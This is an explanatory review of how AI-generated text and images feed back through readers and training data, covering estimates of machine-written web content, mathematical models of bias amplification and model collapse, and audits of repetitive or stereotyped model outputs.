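# Which ideas AI systems amplify as their outputs recirculate through people and training data

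## How AI outputs recirculate, and what it means for an idea to be amplified

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. It learns to do this from a huge collection of existing writing, the largest source of which is the public web. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used such models to write web pages, articles, homework and letters, which other people then read. Some of this text stays online, where AI companies collect it to build the next model. AI-generated images recirculate in a similar way. An idea that appears a little too often in AI outputs may therefore come back to readers, and to later models, many times.

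### The loop, step by step

Suppose the owner of a guesthouse asks a chatbot for a page about her town, and the draft mentions the town's famous herring festival, which is real but minor. She publishes the page. A guest reads it, tells friends about the festival and mentions it in a review. Some weeks later a crawler, a program that fetches pages by following links, stores both the page and the review. The nonprofit Common Crawl runs one large public crawl, which has archived the web since 2008 and completes a new snapshot about once a month. An AI developer downloads the archive and filters it, typically by stripping out menus, removing duplicates, discarding pages that look like junk and deciding how much weight to give the rest beside books, code and other material. The developer then trains a new model on what is left. Preference tuning usually follows, in which human or model judges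 rate the new model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers that rate higher. The festival is now slightly more likely to come up when somebody asks the model about the town.

The chatbot's output spreads by two routes in this story. On the human route, people take up what they read and pass it on. On the training route, a crawl collects the output, which then becomes data for a later model. The human route can take a minute, and much of it runs through private chats that no crawler reaches. The training route has to wait for the next crawl and the next training run, but whatever gets through can affect answers to everyone who uses the new model. The routes also mix. The guest got the festival from a machine but wrote the review herself, so software that looks for machine-written text would have no reason to flag it.

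### Selection, transformation and attractors

People have always altered ideas in passing them on, and the field of cultural evolution studies how. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) traces the field to models that Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman built half a century ago with tools borrowed from population genetics. Two processes matter most here. Selection means that people copy some ideas more often than others. Transformation means that ideas change as people copy them, whichever ideas they copy.

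Much of the experimental work on selection concerns content biases, which are tendencies to notice, remember or pass on some kinds of content more than others, regardless of the source. Researchers look for them with transmission chains, in which one participant reads a story and writes it down from memory, the next does the same with that version, and so on. According to Derex and colleagues' summary of these experiments, negative information survives better than positive, social information better than non-social, and details that fit a stereotype better than details that contradict it. Language models show many of the same biases when they summarize the same material.

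Transformation can have no consistent direction. In one experiment that Derex and colleagues describe, participants resized a picture of a handaxe to match the previous person's version as exactly as they could. Everyone made small errors in both directions, and nothing pulled the handaxes towards any particular size. Across many separate chains, the average size should then stay the same while the spread of sizes grows. The spread did grow, at about the rate expected from the limits of human eyesight.

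Often, though, the errors go in the same direction. The anthropologist Dan Sperber built cultural attraction theory on this observation. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, describes its focus as biased transformation, in contrast to theories that put selection first. On Sperber's view, people rarely copy an idea; they rebuild it from what they heard and what they already believe, and the rebuilt versions cluster around certain forms, called attractors. If ten people hear ten different accounts of why a colleague left, and each retelling shifts a little towards "she fell out with the boss", that explanation becomes the dominant one even though nobody chose it over a rival. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, review experiments in which large groups invented shared categories for unfamiliar things.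 They report that even weak individual biases drew the groups towards similar systems, despite wide differences between the people in them.

A language model can both select information, as when it summarizes a report and drops half the facts, and transform it, as when it rewrites a blunt paragraph as a balanced one. The distinction matters for measuring recirculation, because a count of which texts people choose to share will capture selection but miss transformation.

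*Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) brought AI into this framework. It defines machine culture as "culture mediated or generated by machines" and argues that machines now contribute to all three parts of an evolutionary process. They add variation by producing new material, transmit what they have learned from human writing, and select when a recommendation system decides what a user will see next. The paper's best-documented case of AI output spreading through people is the board game Go. The quality of professional players' decisions barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose abruptly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Players copied the program's moves, but they also began to play moves unlike either AlphaGo's or those of earlier human players, which suggests that contact with a machine can widen people's repertoire as well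 as narrow it.

AlphaGo is an unusual case, however. It learned largely by playing against itself, and because every game of Go has a winner, the results showed which new moves were good. Language models learn mainly to reproduce human writing, which has no comparable measure of success. Brinkmann and colleagues offer mostly conjectures about these models, and label them as such. One is that biases have stronger effects the more times ideas are passed on. Another is that people and machines with different biases might together preserve ideas that either would lose alone, though the mismatch could equally cause more to be lost each time an idea passes between them.

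### Amplification, volume and variety

An idea is amplified when its share of what people and machines say or write is larger after a pass through the loop than before it. Suppose 10 of 100 texts mention the herring festival, and a year later 15 of 300 do. The number of mentions has risen, but the share has fallen from 10 percent to 5, so the festival has not been amplified. Because AI makes text very easy to produce, almost every idea now gets more mentions, and raw counts are a poor guide to amplification.

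Let s be the fraction of all text that machines write, h the idea's share of human text, and a its share of machine text. After a single pass, the idea's share of all text is (1 − s)h + sa, which differs from h by s(a − h). If machines write a quarter of the text and mention the festival in 20 percent of it, while people mention it in 10 percent of theirs, the overall share rises to 12.5 percent. If machines and people mention it equally often, the overall share stays the same however much text machines write. The formula leaves out the human route, in which reading machine text changes what people write and so changes h.

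Homogenization is a decrease in the differences between the outputs of different people or models. It often accompanies amplification, but an idea can be amplified without it. For example, if a minority view grows from 10 percent of outputs to 30 percent, it has been amplified, and the outputs have become more varied.

Variety can also fall when no idea has an advantage. Suppose ten writers each have a different idea, and in each later round ten new writers each copy a writer from the previous round at random. On average, only about six and a half ideas survive the first round of copying, because some writers are copied more than once and others not at all. An idea that disappears cannot return. The chance that two randomly picked texts (possibly the same one twice) contain different ideas starts at 90 percent and averages 31 percent after ten rounds. Eventually only one idea is left. Its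 share has grown from a tenth of the pool to all of it, which looks like strong amplification, but a different idea would probably win if the process started over. Such chance losses contribute to model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' outputs lose information about the original data, starting with whatever was rare.

So evidence that AI amplifies a *particular* idea must show that idea gaining across repeated runs or from many different starting points, not just in one loop.

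### How much of the web is machine-written

The fraction s is hard to measure. In the most careful attempt so far, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that 23.6 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from near zero before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

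They deliberately over-sampled important sites. They ranked domains by PageRank, a score that rises with the number of links to a site and gives more weight to links from sites that are themselves heavily linked. They included all of the roughly 900 most central domains and random samples of the others, drew pages at random within each domain, and reweighted the results to match the whole crawl. They excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

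Visokay and colleagues identified machine-written pages with two detectors, programs that classify text by its statistical patterns. Open Pangram learned from labelled examples, while Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. Both make mistakes. Open Pangram caught 72 percent of the fully machine-written English texts in a standard test collection, and it wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022, when almost no text was machine-written. These two rates allow a simple correction. If the detector flags 25 percent of pages, the true share p satisfies 0.25 = 0.72p + 0.045(1 − p), which gives about 30 percent. If it flags 5 percent, the true share is under 1 percent. Visokay and colleagues fitted a much fuller version of this correction, with separate error rates for different languages, kinds of site and page lengths.

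Their stated margin, 22.9 to 24.4 percent, is too narrow. Newer models write differently, and the data are not enough to separate a rise in machine text from a rise in false alarms. The main analysis assumes that the detectors' error rates shifted once, after 2021. In a small pilot that let the false-alarm rate vary from month to month, the final estimate ranged from 9 to 22 percent. The 17 percent figure for pages without any English is even less certain, because Open Pangram detected only 36 percent of the non-English machine text in its test. Machine text has almost certainly increased a lot, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

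Other published figures range from 10 to 74 percent. The lowest is from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study. The Pew team ran Open Pangram on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and flagged 10 percent of the pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues, using the same archive and partly the same detector, put English-only pages at 32.8 percent a month later. Some of the gap arises because the Pew team did not limit its sample to pages with a substantial main text. Visokay and colleagues calculate that without this limit, the detector would flag 13 to 19 percent of English pages. The Pew figure also counts only flagged pages, with no correction for machine text that the detector missed. Part of the difference remains unexplained, since even the low estimate of 13 percent flagged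 is above Pew's 10 percent.

A larger source of disagreement is whether a study counts everything online or only what is new. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, counted new websites and found that about 35 percent of those published by mid-2025 were machine-written or machine-assisted. They drew 33 monthly samples of English-language sites from the Internet Archive and used a commercial version of Pangram, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. They did not correct for Pangram's errors. Pew Research Center also found 35 percent among pages published after ChatGPT's release, and presents the two results as broadly in line. The match is weaker than it looks, because only 10 to 15 percent of the Pew pages carried a publication date, those pages are not a random subset, and they had accumulated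 over three and a half years, whereas Dolezal and colleagues' figure describes what was new in mid-2025.

Higher numbers come from narrower samples or looser definitions. Graphite, a marketing firm, reported in 2026 that nearly half of new English-language articles were mainly machine-written, and that this share had been roughly flat since early 2025. *The web is still mostly written by humans, study finds*, a news story on the firm's earlier count, gives the miss rate of Graphite's detector as 0.6 percent, but Graphite measured that on an easy test, using articles it had generated itself with a single model. The flat share seems to conflict with the acceleration that Visokay and colleagues found. They could both be right if growth has moved from articles to the pages of small businesses and local organizations, though nobody appears to have checked. The 74 percent is a 2025 headline figure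 from Ahrefs, a maker of search-marketing software, and is listed in the references of *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by machine text. It counts new pages that "include" AI content, which can mean a single paragraph.

All these studies measure wording. Most of them count a page as AI text if its owner wrote it and a chatbot polished it, even though the ideas may be entirely hers.

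### From the crawl to the reader and the training set

The machine-written share of pages, about a quarter, also differs from the machine-written share of what people read. In August 2026, 11.6 percent of pages were machine-written on the most central sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, compared with 27.5 percent on the least central, which included a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder. The share was about 6 percent on American government and university domains and 29.5 percent on .com. The central sites presumably get far more visitors per page. But Common Crawl does not reach text behind logins or inside apps, and the minimum length excludes single posts and comments. The estimates therefore don't cover most social media or conversations with chatbots, where people encounter machine text most directly.

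Even less is known about the training route. Visokay and colleagues point out that developers build widely used training sets from filtered Common Crawl text, and that the effect on later models depends on how much weight each part gets. None of these studies follows pages through a developer's filters, which could raise or lower the machine-written share. Favoring much-linked sites should lower it, while discarding short pages should raise it, since 30 percent of long pages contained machine text, compared with 15 percent of short ones. Keeping only English pages would also raise it.

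AI outputs also enter training data by routes other than crawled web pages. Developers deliberately use models to write training text, much of which never appears on the web. They also pay people for original writing and judgments, but Brinkmann and colleagues noted that by 2023 researchers estimated that many of the supposedly human texts on crowdsourcing platforms had been written with a machine's help.

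## Mathematical models: how small biases grow under repetition

Suppose a language model mentions the herring festival slightly too often. If nobody reuses its output, the error ends there. If people copy the output and later models learn from it, the excess can fade, settle at a modest level, or grow until every description of the town includes the festival. Simple calculations show what determines the outcome and which quantities are worth measuring. Their numbers are not forecasts, because they leave out almost everything about real language models.

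### Losing rare ideas by chance

An idea that appears in a fraction p of documents has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of being absent from a random sample of n documents. In a sample of 100, an idea found in 1 percent of documents has about a 37 percent chance of being absent (0.99¹⁰⁰), while an idea found in 10 percent has about a 1 in 38,000 chance. A model that learns only from the sample has no examples of the missing idea to reproduce, and if the next model learns only from that model's output, the idea is permanently lost.

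Larger samples still miss some ideas, though the ones they miss tend to be rarer. An idea that appears in one document out of a million has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a random sample of a million documents.

As with the ten writers who copied one another at random, these losses don't favor any particular idea. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists this kind of sampling error as one of three sources of model collapse. The other two are a model that cannot represent its data fully and training that fails to find the best fit. Those last two errors may well go in the same direction every time, which would favor some ideas over others.

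The calculation does not apply if a lost idea can return. Old pages often stay online, people keep having the idea, and a model may be able to reconstruct it from related things it has learned.

### Learning from the previous learner

In iterated learning, each learner sees only examples that the previous learner produced. Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017), in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, describe an experiment of this kind that two of them had run earlier. Participants learned a tiny invented language that marked plurals unpredictably with "fip" or "tay". Most people reproduced the mixture fairly faithfully. But when each participant learned from the previous one's answers, the most common result after five participants was a language in which some nouns always took "fip" and others always took "tay". Repeated learning had amplified a preference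 for regularity that barely showed in individuals.

In the usual mathematical model, each learner starts with a prior, meaning expectations held before seeing any evidence, and revises it by the rules of probability. The learner then adopts one hypothesis and speaks based on it. In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved that if learners choose a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how strongly they believe it, the chain of learners eventually reflects their shared prior, whatever language it started with. That same year, Simon Kirby, Mike Dowman and Griffiths showed that learners who always choose the most likely hypothesis can exaggerate the prior.

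Suppose a language has two plural markers, "fip" and "tay", and two kinds of speaker. Fip speakers use "fip" for 80 percent of plurals and "tay" for the rest, and tay speakers do the reverse. Each learner in a chain hears two plurals from the previous speaker, then becomes one kind of speaker or the other. Before hearing anything, every learner believes there is a 60 percent chance that the previous speaker is a fip speaker. If learners choose in proportion to their updated beliefs, fip speakers end up as 60 percent of the chain, the same as the prior.

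If every learner now chooses the likelier option, a learner who hears one "fip" and one "tay" becomes a fip speaker, because the two words cancel out and the prior breaks the tie. The pupil of a fip speaker switches only after hearing "tay" twice, which happens 4 percent of the time (0.2²). The pupil of a tay speaker switches after hearing "fip" at least once, which happens 36 percent of the time (1 − 0.8²). The two flows balance when fip speakers make up 90 percent of learners. A prior of 51 percent would give the same result, because the prior only breaks ties. In chains like this, the final share depends mostly on how noisy the evidence is and hardly at all on the strength of the bias.

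A language model that picks each word in proportion to its probability loosely resembles the learners who choose at random. Settings that favor the most likely words make it more like the learners who exaggerate.

Learning from many people can hide a bias instead. Smith and colleagues simulated chains in which each generation had one, two, five or ten members, and every newcomer learned from the whole previous generation. With ten members, the original mixture of "fip" and "tay" was largely intact after five generations. One person might happen to overuse "fip" with pigs and another with cows, and these differences cancel out when learners pool what they hear. The mixture survived even when the simulated learners strongly preferred regularity, as long as they didn't track who had said what.

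Pooling cancels only quirks that differ between speakers. Language models learn from millions of people, which should help cancel such quirks, but if everyone slightly preferred "fip", a larger group would not remove that preference. A handful of AI models trained on similar data may well share preferences of that sort.

### A formula for attractors

It is debatable whether a language model has anything like a person's prior. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, avoid the question by describing only where texts start and where they finish. They gave a model a text with an instruction, for example to rephrase it, passed the result to a fresh copy of the same model, and continued for 50 steps. They did this with 20 starting texts, five times each, and scored the texts on properties such as positivity. Then they fitted a straight line:

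final = I + s × initial

Here s is the fraction of any starting difference that remains after the chain, and I is the final score that the line predicts for a text that starts at zero. If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings the score closer and closer to I/(1 − s). They call this limit the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength.

If I = 0.3 and s = 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, a text that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. It then moves to 0.56 and 0.53, approaching 0.5. A text that starts at 0.1 approaches 0.5 from below, through 0.34, 0.44 and 0.47. The strength is 0.6, so each application of the formula removes 60 percent of the remaining distance to 0.5. Each application represents a chain of 50 rewrites, so these three moves take 150 rewrites.

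A straight line can mislead when texts settle at two different places, as positivity did with two of the models that Perez and colleagues tested. The line then gives a single position between them, where few texts may end up. High strength also doesn't imply that texts become more alike. If the final scores were random and unrelated to the initial ones, s would be 0 and the strength would be 1, the maximum, even with scores scattered over the whole scale.

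### Choosing which outputs to keep

People don't publish everything a model produces. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user asks for a larger version of a favorite. The public dataset JourneyDB collects only these favorites. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens if each new model learns from the outputs people chose from the previous model.

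They give every output x a reward r(x), a score for how much users like it. A user choosing among several outputs picks each with probability proportional to e^r. In the limit of very many candidates, one round of choosing and retraining gives

new share of x = old share of x × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over all outputs)

Between two outputs, the average cancels out, so each round multiplies their odds by e raised to the difference in their rewards. If that factor is 1.5 and an idea starts in 5 percent of outputs (odds of 1 to 19), ten rounds multiply its odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The odds are then roughly 3 to 1, which puts the idea in about 75 percent of outputs.

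Users choose from a limited number of pictures. With K candidates, an output's share can grow at most K-fold in one round, and it usually grows far less. In the same example, the idea reaches about 50 percent in ten rounds when users choose from four candidates, and 25 percent when they choose from two. With so few candidates, users often see no output that contains the idea, so they can't choose it.

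As long as there are at least two candidates, their number affects only how quickly the model reaches its final state. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the outputs with the highest reward eventually replace all others, and that outputs tied for the highest reward keep their original proportions to each other. A slight preference therefore has the same final result as a strong one. They also found that, with many candidates, repeated retraining on favorites is mathematically equivalent to preference tuning with an ever weaker penalty for departing from the original model. Users who post only the pictures they like are in effect tuning the next model, whether or not its developer intends it.

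Ferbach and colleagues then tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round their model generated 50,000 images, and an automatic classifier, standing in for the user, chose 2,500 for retraining. When the classifier favored images resembling airplanes, the model produced almost nothing else within ten rounds. Another test favored images that the classifier could identify confidently, whatever they showed. The classes' shares of the output still diverged, because the classifier had higher confidence on some classes than others. So a preference that seems neutral, such as one for clear pictures, can amplify particular subjects.

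The mathematics assumes that the new model learns the chosen outputs perfectly and that people's tastes never change. But people might tire of what they see everywhere, or come to expect it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the analysis to preferences that change along with the model and identifies drifting preferences and a collapse in diversity as the main risks.

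The formula also doesn't fully match the example that inspired it. A Midjourney user chooses among four images generated from the same request. That choice can change what butterflies look like in the next dataset, but not, by itself, how often people ask for them.

### Fresh human data as an anchor

The takeover results all assume that no new human material arrives. Suppose instead that a fraction f of each round's data is human, and that people express an idea in a fraction h of what they write. The model learns the idea's current share x, but whenever it would have written something else, it switches to the idea with probability c. The share in the next round is

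f × h + (1 − f) × [x + c(1 − x)]

Suppose an idea appears in 20 percent of what people write, and people supply half of the training data in each round. A model supplies the other half, and its output adds the idea to 10 percent of the text that lacked it. If x is the idea's share in one round, its share in the next is 0.15 + 0.45x, which has the same form as the attractor formula, with I = 0.15 and s = 0.45. The share rises from 20 percent to 24, then to about 26, and settles near 27. Without human data, it reaches 72 percent after ten rounds and keeps rising towards 100.

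The result depends heavily on the share of the data that people supply. If they supply three quarters, roughly their share of web pages in August 2026, the idea settles at 23 percent. If they supply a tenth, it settles at 58 percent.

The size of the bias also matters, in a way it did not for retraining on favorites alone. With half the data human and a conversion rate of 1 percent instead of 10, the idea settles at just under 21 percent, barely above its share among people. With no human data, even this small bias lets the idea take over completely, although it takes 47 rounds to reach half of all outputs. Fresh human data therefore keep the effect of a small bias small, and anyone who claims that tiny biases will grow large needs to explain why the human supply runs out or stops being independent.

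*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) gives a more optimistic result. In its setting, fresh human and machine data arrive in every round, the developer keeps the data from earlier rounds, and each model trains on everything accumulated so far. The paper proves that the model converges to the human distribution. If the human data have a constant skew, the model converges to the skewed distribution.

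The results differ because Wang and colleagues assume that a model given enough data comes arbitrarily close to whatever those data contain, whereas the model in the anchoring example keeps its 10 percent conversion rate forever. The anchoring example seems closer to how chatbots work, since developers use preference tuning to move them away from their training data. Convergence can also be very slow. When human data are the limiting factor, the upper bound on the error shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds raised to the power −α, where α is the human fraction. Halving the bound takes about six times as many rounds when α is 40 percent and about a thousand times as many when α is 10 percent.

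Ferbach and colleagues also tested anchoring by mixing two real photographs with every chosen image. The classes stayed roughly even, while the average reward rose and then leveled off. Their proof that the model stays near the real data holds only if chosen outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates offered for each choice. For Midjourney, which offers four, that means less than a quarter.

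The mathematical models above assume that human writing is independent of AI output. *RAG Collapse* (2026), a study of AI systems that look up documents before answering, describes how this assumption fails. A journalist writing about the best movie of all time asks ChatGPT for a list, then writes every word of the article herself. The article counts as human writing, but its choice of movies came from ChatGPT.

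Suppose people in the anchoring example form half their views independently, with the idea holding its 20 percent share of those, and take the other half from whatever is circulating. The idea then settles at 33 percent instead of 27. If they take all their views from what is circulating, it rises to 100 percent, even though people still write half the text.

### Knowledge collapse

If AI answers are easy to get and good enough, people may also stop looking for the knowledge those answers leave out. Peterson (2024) modeled this in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* with 25 simulated people over 100 rounds. The model represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, a person can pay full price for a random draw from the whole curve, buy a cheaper AI draw that comes only from the middle, or do nothing. Public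 knowledge is an estimate of the curve based on the latest 100 draws.

People in Peterson's model earn more from draws that bring public knowledge closer to the truth, so they have more reason to seek rare knowledge when others neglect it. Discounting AI draws still moved public knowledge further from the truth. Peterson measured the distance between the two on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.09 without a discount, 0.22 with a 20 percent discount, and 0.40 with a 50 percent discount. The paper describes the last figure as 3.2 times further from the truth, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.

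Much of the narrowing in this model depends on two assumptions. First, in the default setting, the AI never supplies anything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which excludes over two fifths of all knowledge. When the cutoff is two standard deviations, the effect is minimal. Second, a new generation arrives every ten rounds and assumes that existing public knowledge is all there is. Without that turnover, public knowledge still has thinner tails than it should, but it doesn't keep narrowing. The damage is also smaller when people learn quickly that rare knowledge is valuable.

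Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, study the total amount of shared knowledge instead of its breadth. Their example is investing, which requires general knowledge about stocks and bonds as well as knowledge of one's own circumstances. People acquire both by studying, and the general knowledge they gain also helps others. An AI that gives accurate personal advice removes much of the reason to study, so people add less to the community's general knowledge.

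If X is the precision of shared knowledge, C is what the current generation's study adds and D is how much the world changes between generations, then

1/next X = 1/(X + C) + D

With D = 0.5 and C = 1, X stays at 1. If AI advice permanently halves C, X falls to 0.78 from the direct effect alone. General knowledge makes studying one's own case worthwhile, so a smaller stock of it reduces effort further.

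Acemoglu and colleagues show that this spiral can reduce shared knowledge to zero only if the elasticity of effort is above 4, meaning that a 10 percent drop in the payoff from studying reduces effort by more than a third. Above that threshold, a sufficiently accurate AI causes this collapse from any starting point, while a less accurate one causes it only where shared knowledge is already low. Below the threshold, AI still reduces shared knowledge, but not to zero.

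Nobody seems to know the real elasticity. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) makes this criticism, and also objects that Acemoglu and colleagues' main model includes no AI that creates general knowledge, an assumption it considers increasingly hard to defend. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's role in designing new proteins. In an extension where AI generates some general knowledge, they find that the collapsed state still contains some. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model makes its choices and disappears, leaving no older people to teach the young, and argues that including them would change the results on stability. This seems right about the threshold of 4, though older people would at most delay the decline unless they kept learning themselves.

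In Rogers' paradox, a related puzzle from the study of social learning, copying can take less effort than learning for oneself and still leave a population no better off, because copiers multiply until too few people are learning anything new. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations in which people can also copy from an AI that tracks the population's average. The paradox remained, except when people could reject a copied answer that failed and learn for themselves. This condition is more hopeful than requiring people to be independent of AI, but it works only for ideas whose failure people can notice.

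How the AI collects knowledge may matter too. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues) models a system that learns from people's beliefs and feeds those beliefs back to them. If the system updates too quickly, no choice of training weights reliably improves learning across a broad range of conditions. In the model, replacing specialized local systems with one global system also makes learning worse on at least one subject.

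In October 2026, *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (Cawley, 2026) brought the phrase "knowledge collapse" into the technology press in a report on research into a "vicious cycle". The research appears to be a study that the University of Copenhagen had announced a week earlier in *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). For that study, Dustin Wright and colleagues asked 27 language models about 155 topics, using 200 phrasings for each, and extracted about 70 million claims from the answers. Even the most varied model, GPT-5, gave at least 18.7 percent less varied information than a Google search.

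The study compares the output of language models with search results but does not follow what people do with either, so it does not examine a feedback cycle. The finding supports Peterson's assumption that AI answers are narrower than the alternatives, but it leaves open whether people stop looking elsewhere and whether the next generation takes the narrower range to be everything there is.

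## Audits of single outputs: what models over-produce and what they prefer

In an audit of single outputs, researchers give a model the same request many times and count how often an idea appears in the answers, before anyone has copied them or trained on them. The count estimates a, the idea's share of machine text. Whether the idea becomes more common depends on a − h, where h is its share of what people write, so researchers also need to measure h. Many audits measure a carefully and h poorly or not at all.

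### The same answers from different models

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind users send to chatbots, such as asking for a motto or a product description. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored how similar the embeddings were. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 percent of cases, one model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe a line of phone cases. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river.

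In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores exaggerate the sameness. Two answers to the same request share a topic, length and tone, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. The researchers reanalyzed answers from 43 of the original models and found that pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. The original study's same-request pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess sameness remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

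The river appeared in 90 percent of the original models' time metaphors and still appeared in 80.5 percent of 750 new ones from 15 more recent models. But the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither team knows how often people would choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small crowdsourced pilot to find out, then set the results aside because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

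### Stock plots, names and rhymes

Fiction and poetry are easier to audit, because large collections of human work exist for comparison.

Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the opening of a Franz Kafka story in which a lost man asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In 50 of GPT-4's 100 continuations, the policeman tells him to take the second left, and 16 of them mention a bakery. The team then used 100 story openings from Reddit and from Wikipedia's summaries of television episodes. For each human or machine-written story, they had a model continue the same opening many times and counted how often the story's events recurred. Events from machine-written stories recurred often, even when a different model wrote the continuations, while events from human stories rarely did. This shows that models seldom write what people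 write, but not how varied people are, because the study didn't compare different people's stories from the same opening.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four recent models for a story 20,000 times in all, with no further instructions. Of the resulting stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of just 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51 percent, the word "keeper" in 48 percent and a character called Elias in 26.5 percent. "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words in the machine stories and 2.7 times per million in 2,700 contemporary novels, a 900-fold difference. Novels are an imperfect human baseline for short stories written on request, but amateur stories from a Reddit forum for writing prompts had similar rates to the novels.

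Heuser (2025), in *Cultural Collapse*, compared 15,018 poems generated by nine models with four centuries of human poetry. Software detected the rhymes, and a poem counted as rhymed if at least 40 percent of its lines rhymed. For three centuries, between 84 and 91 percent of poems in literary collections rhymed. The share fell to 70 percent in the late nineteenth century, 14 percent in the early twentieth and 4 percent among postwar poets. When the request didn't mention rhyme, 95 percent of the models' poems rhymed, a higher share than in any of these periods.

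Even when asked for unrhymed poems, models rhymed 53 percent of the time, ranging from 25 percent for Llama to 88 percent for Gemini Pro. Some of this is misunderstanding. One of the requests was for blank verse, which has meter but no rhyme, and every model except ChatGPT tended to rhyme it anyway. The historical baseline is also incomplete because literary collections presumably leave out most greeting cards and song lyrics, which still rhyme and may be closer to what many users want. The baseline objection applies less to Heuser's second test, which gave models the first five lines of a real poem to finish in the same style. They rhymed less when the poem was modern, but still significantly more than postwar poets did.

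### Stereotypes and opinions

Stereotypes are harder to spot in single outputs, because one story about a female secretary isn't evidence of a pattern. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in about 650,000 short stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each request specified one trait of the main character, such as religion or income, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. The model filled in the rest, and three other models recorded which traits it had added. The team kept an association between traits if it was statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. Lift is the share of characters with trait A who also have trait B, divided by the share of all characters who have trait B. For example, if 15 percent of Jewish characters worked in finance, compared with 5 percent of all characters, the lift would be 3.

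This procedure found 1,580 associations. Most were harmless, such as older characters being retired. A panel of 247 people in Britain rated 15 percent of the associations as harmful stereotypes, and a quarter of those appeared in at least half of the models. All 23 models gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts unusually often, 12 linked being Jewish to working in finance, and 10 linked high income to being Jewish. Newer and more capable models did no better.

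The harmful associations a model produced depended heavily on the language. About half appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. English stories tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated, while a link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages tied to developing countries. An audit in English alone would therefore miss many of the associations that enter circulation through other languages.

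Lift compares some of a model's characters with its other characters, not with real people or characters in human fiction. Le Jeune and colleagues have therefore shown that models produce these stereotypes and that many models share them, but not that models produce them more often than human writers do. Testing whether the associations grow when models learn from one another requires retraining experiments.

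Heuser found in another test that models can exaggerate diversity as well as stereotypes. He asked 12 models to play a Random House editor recalling, year by year, which authors the firm had published and their race. White authors made up about half of the invented lists for 1950 to 2000, compared with 90 to 95 percent in reality. In similar lists of novelists from 1800 to 2000, most models made 90 to 100 percent of the novelists women, when the true share was 40 to 50 percent.

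The wording of the requests may explain the difference. Heuser's prompt asked for each author's race and listed the options, which invites a model to use all of them, while the stereotypes in StereoTales were details that nobody had asked for. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026), a commentary on earlier research, describes the same split, arguing that preference tuning reduces the bias models express openly but leaves hidden bias in place. If that is right, the same model will often give readers idealized statements about groups and stereotyped stories about their members.

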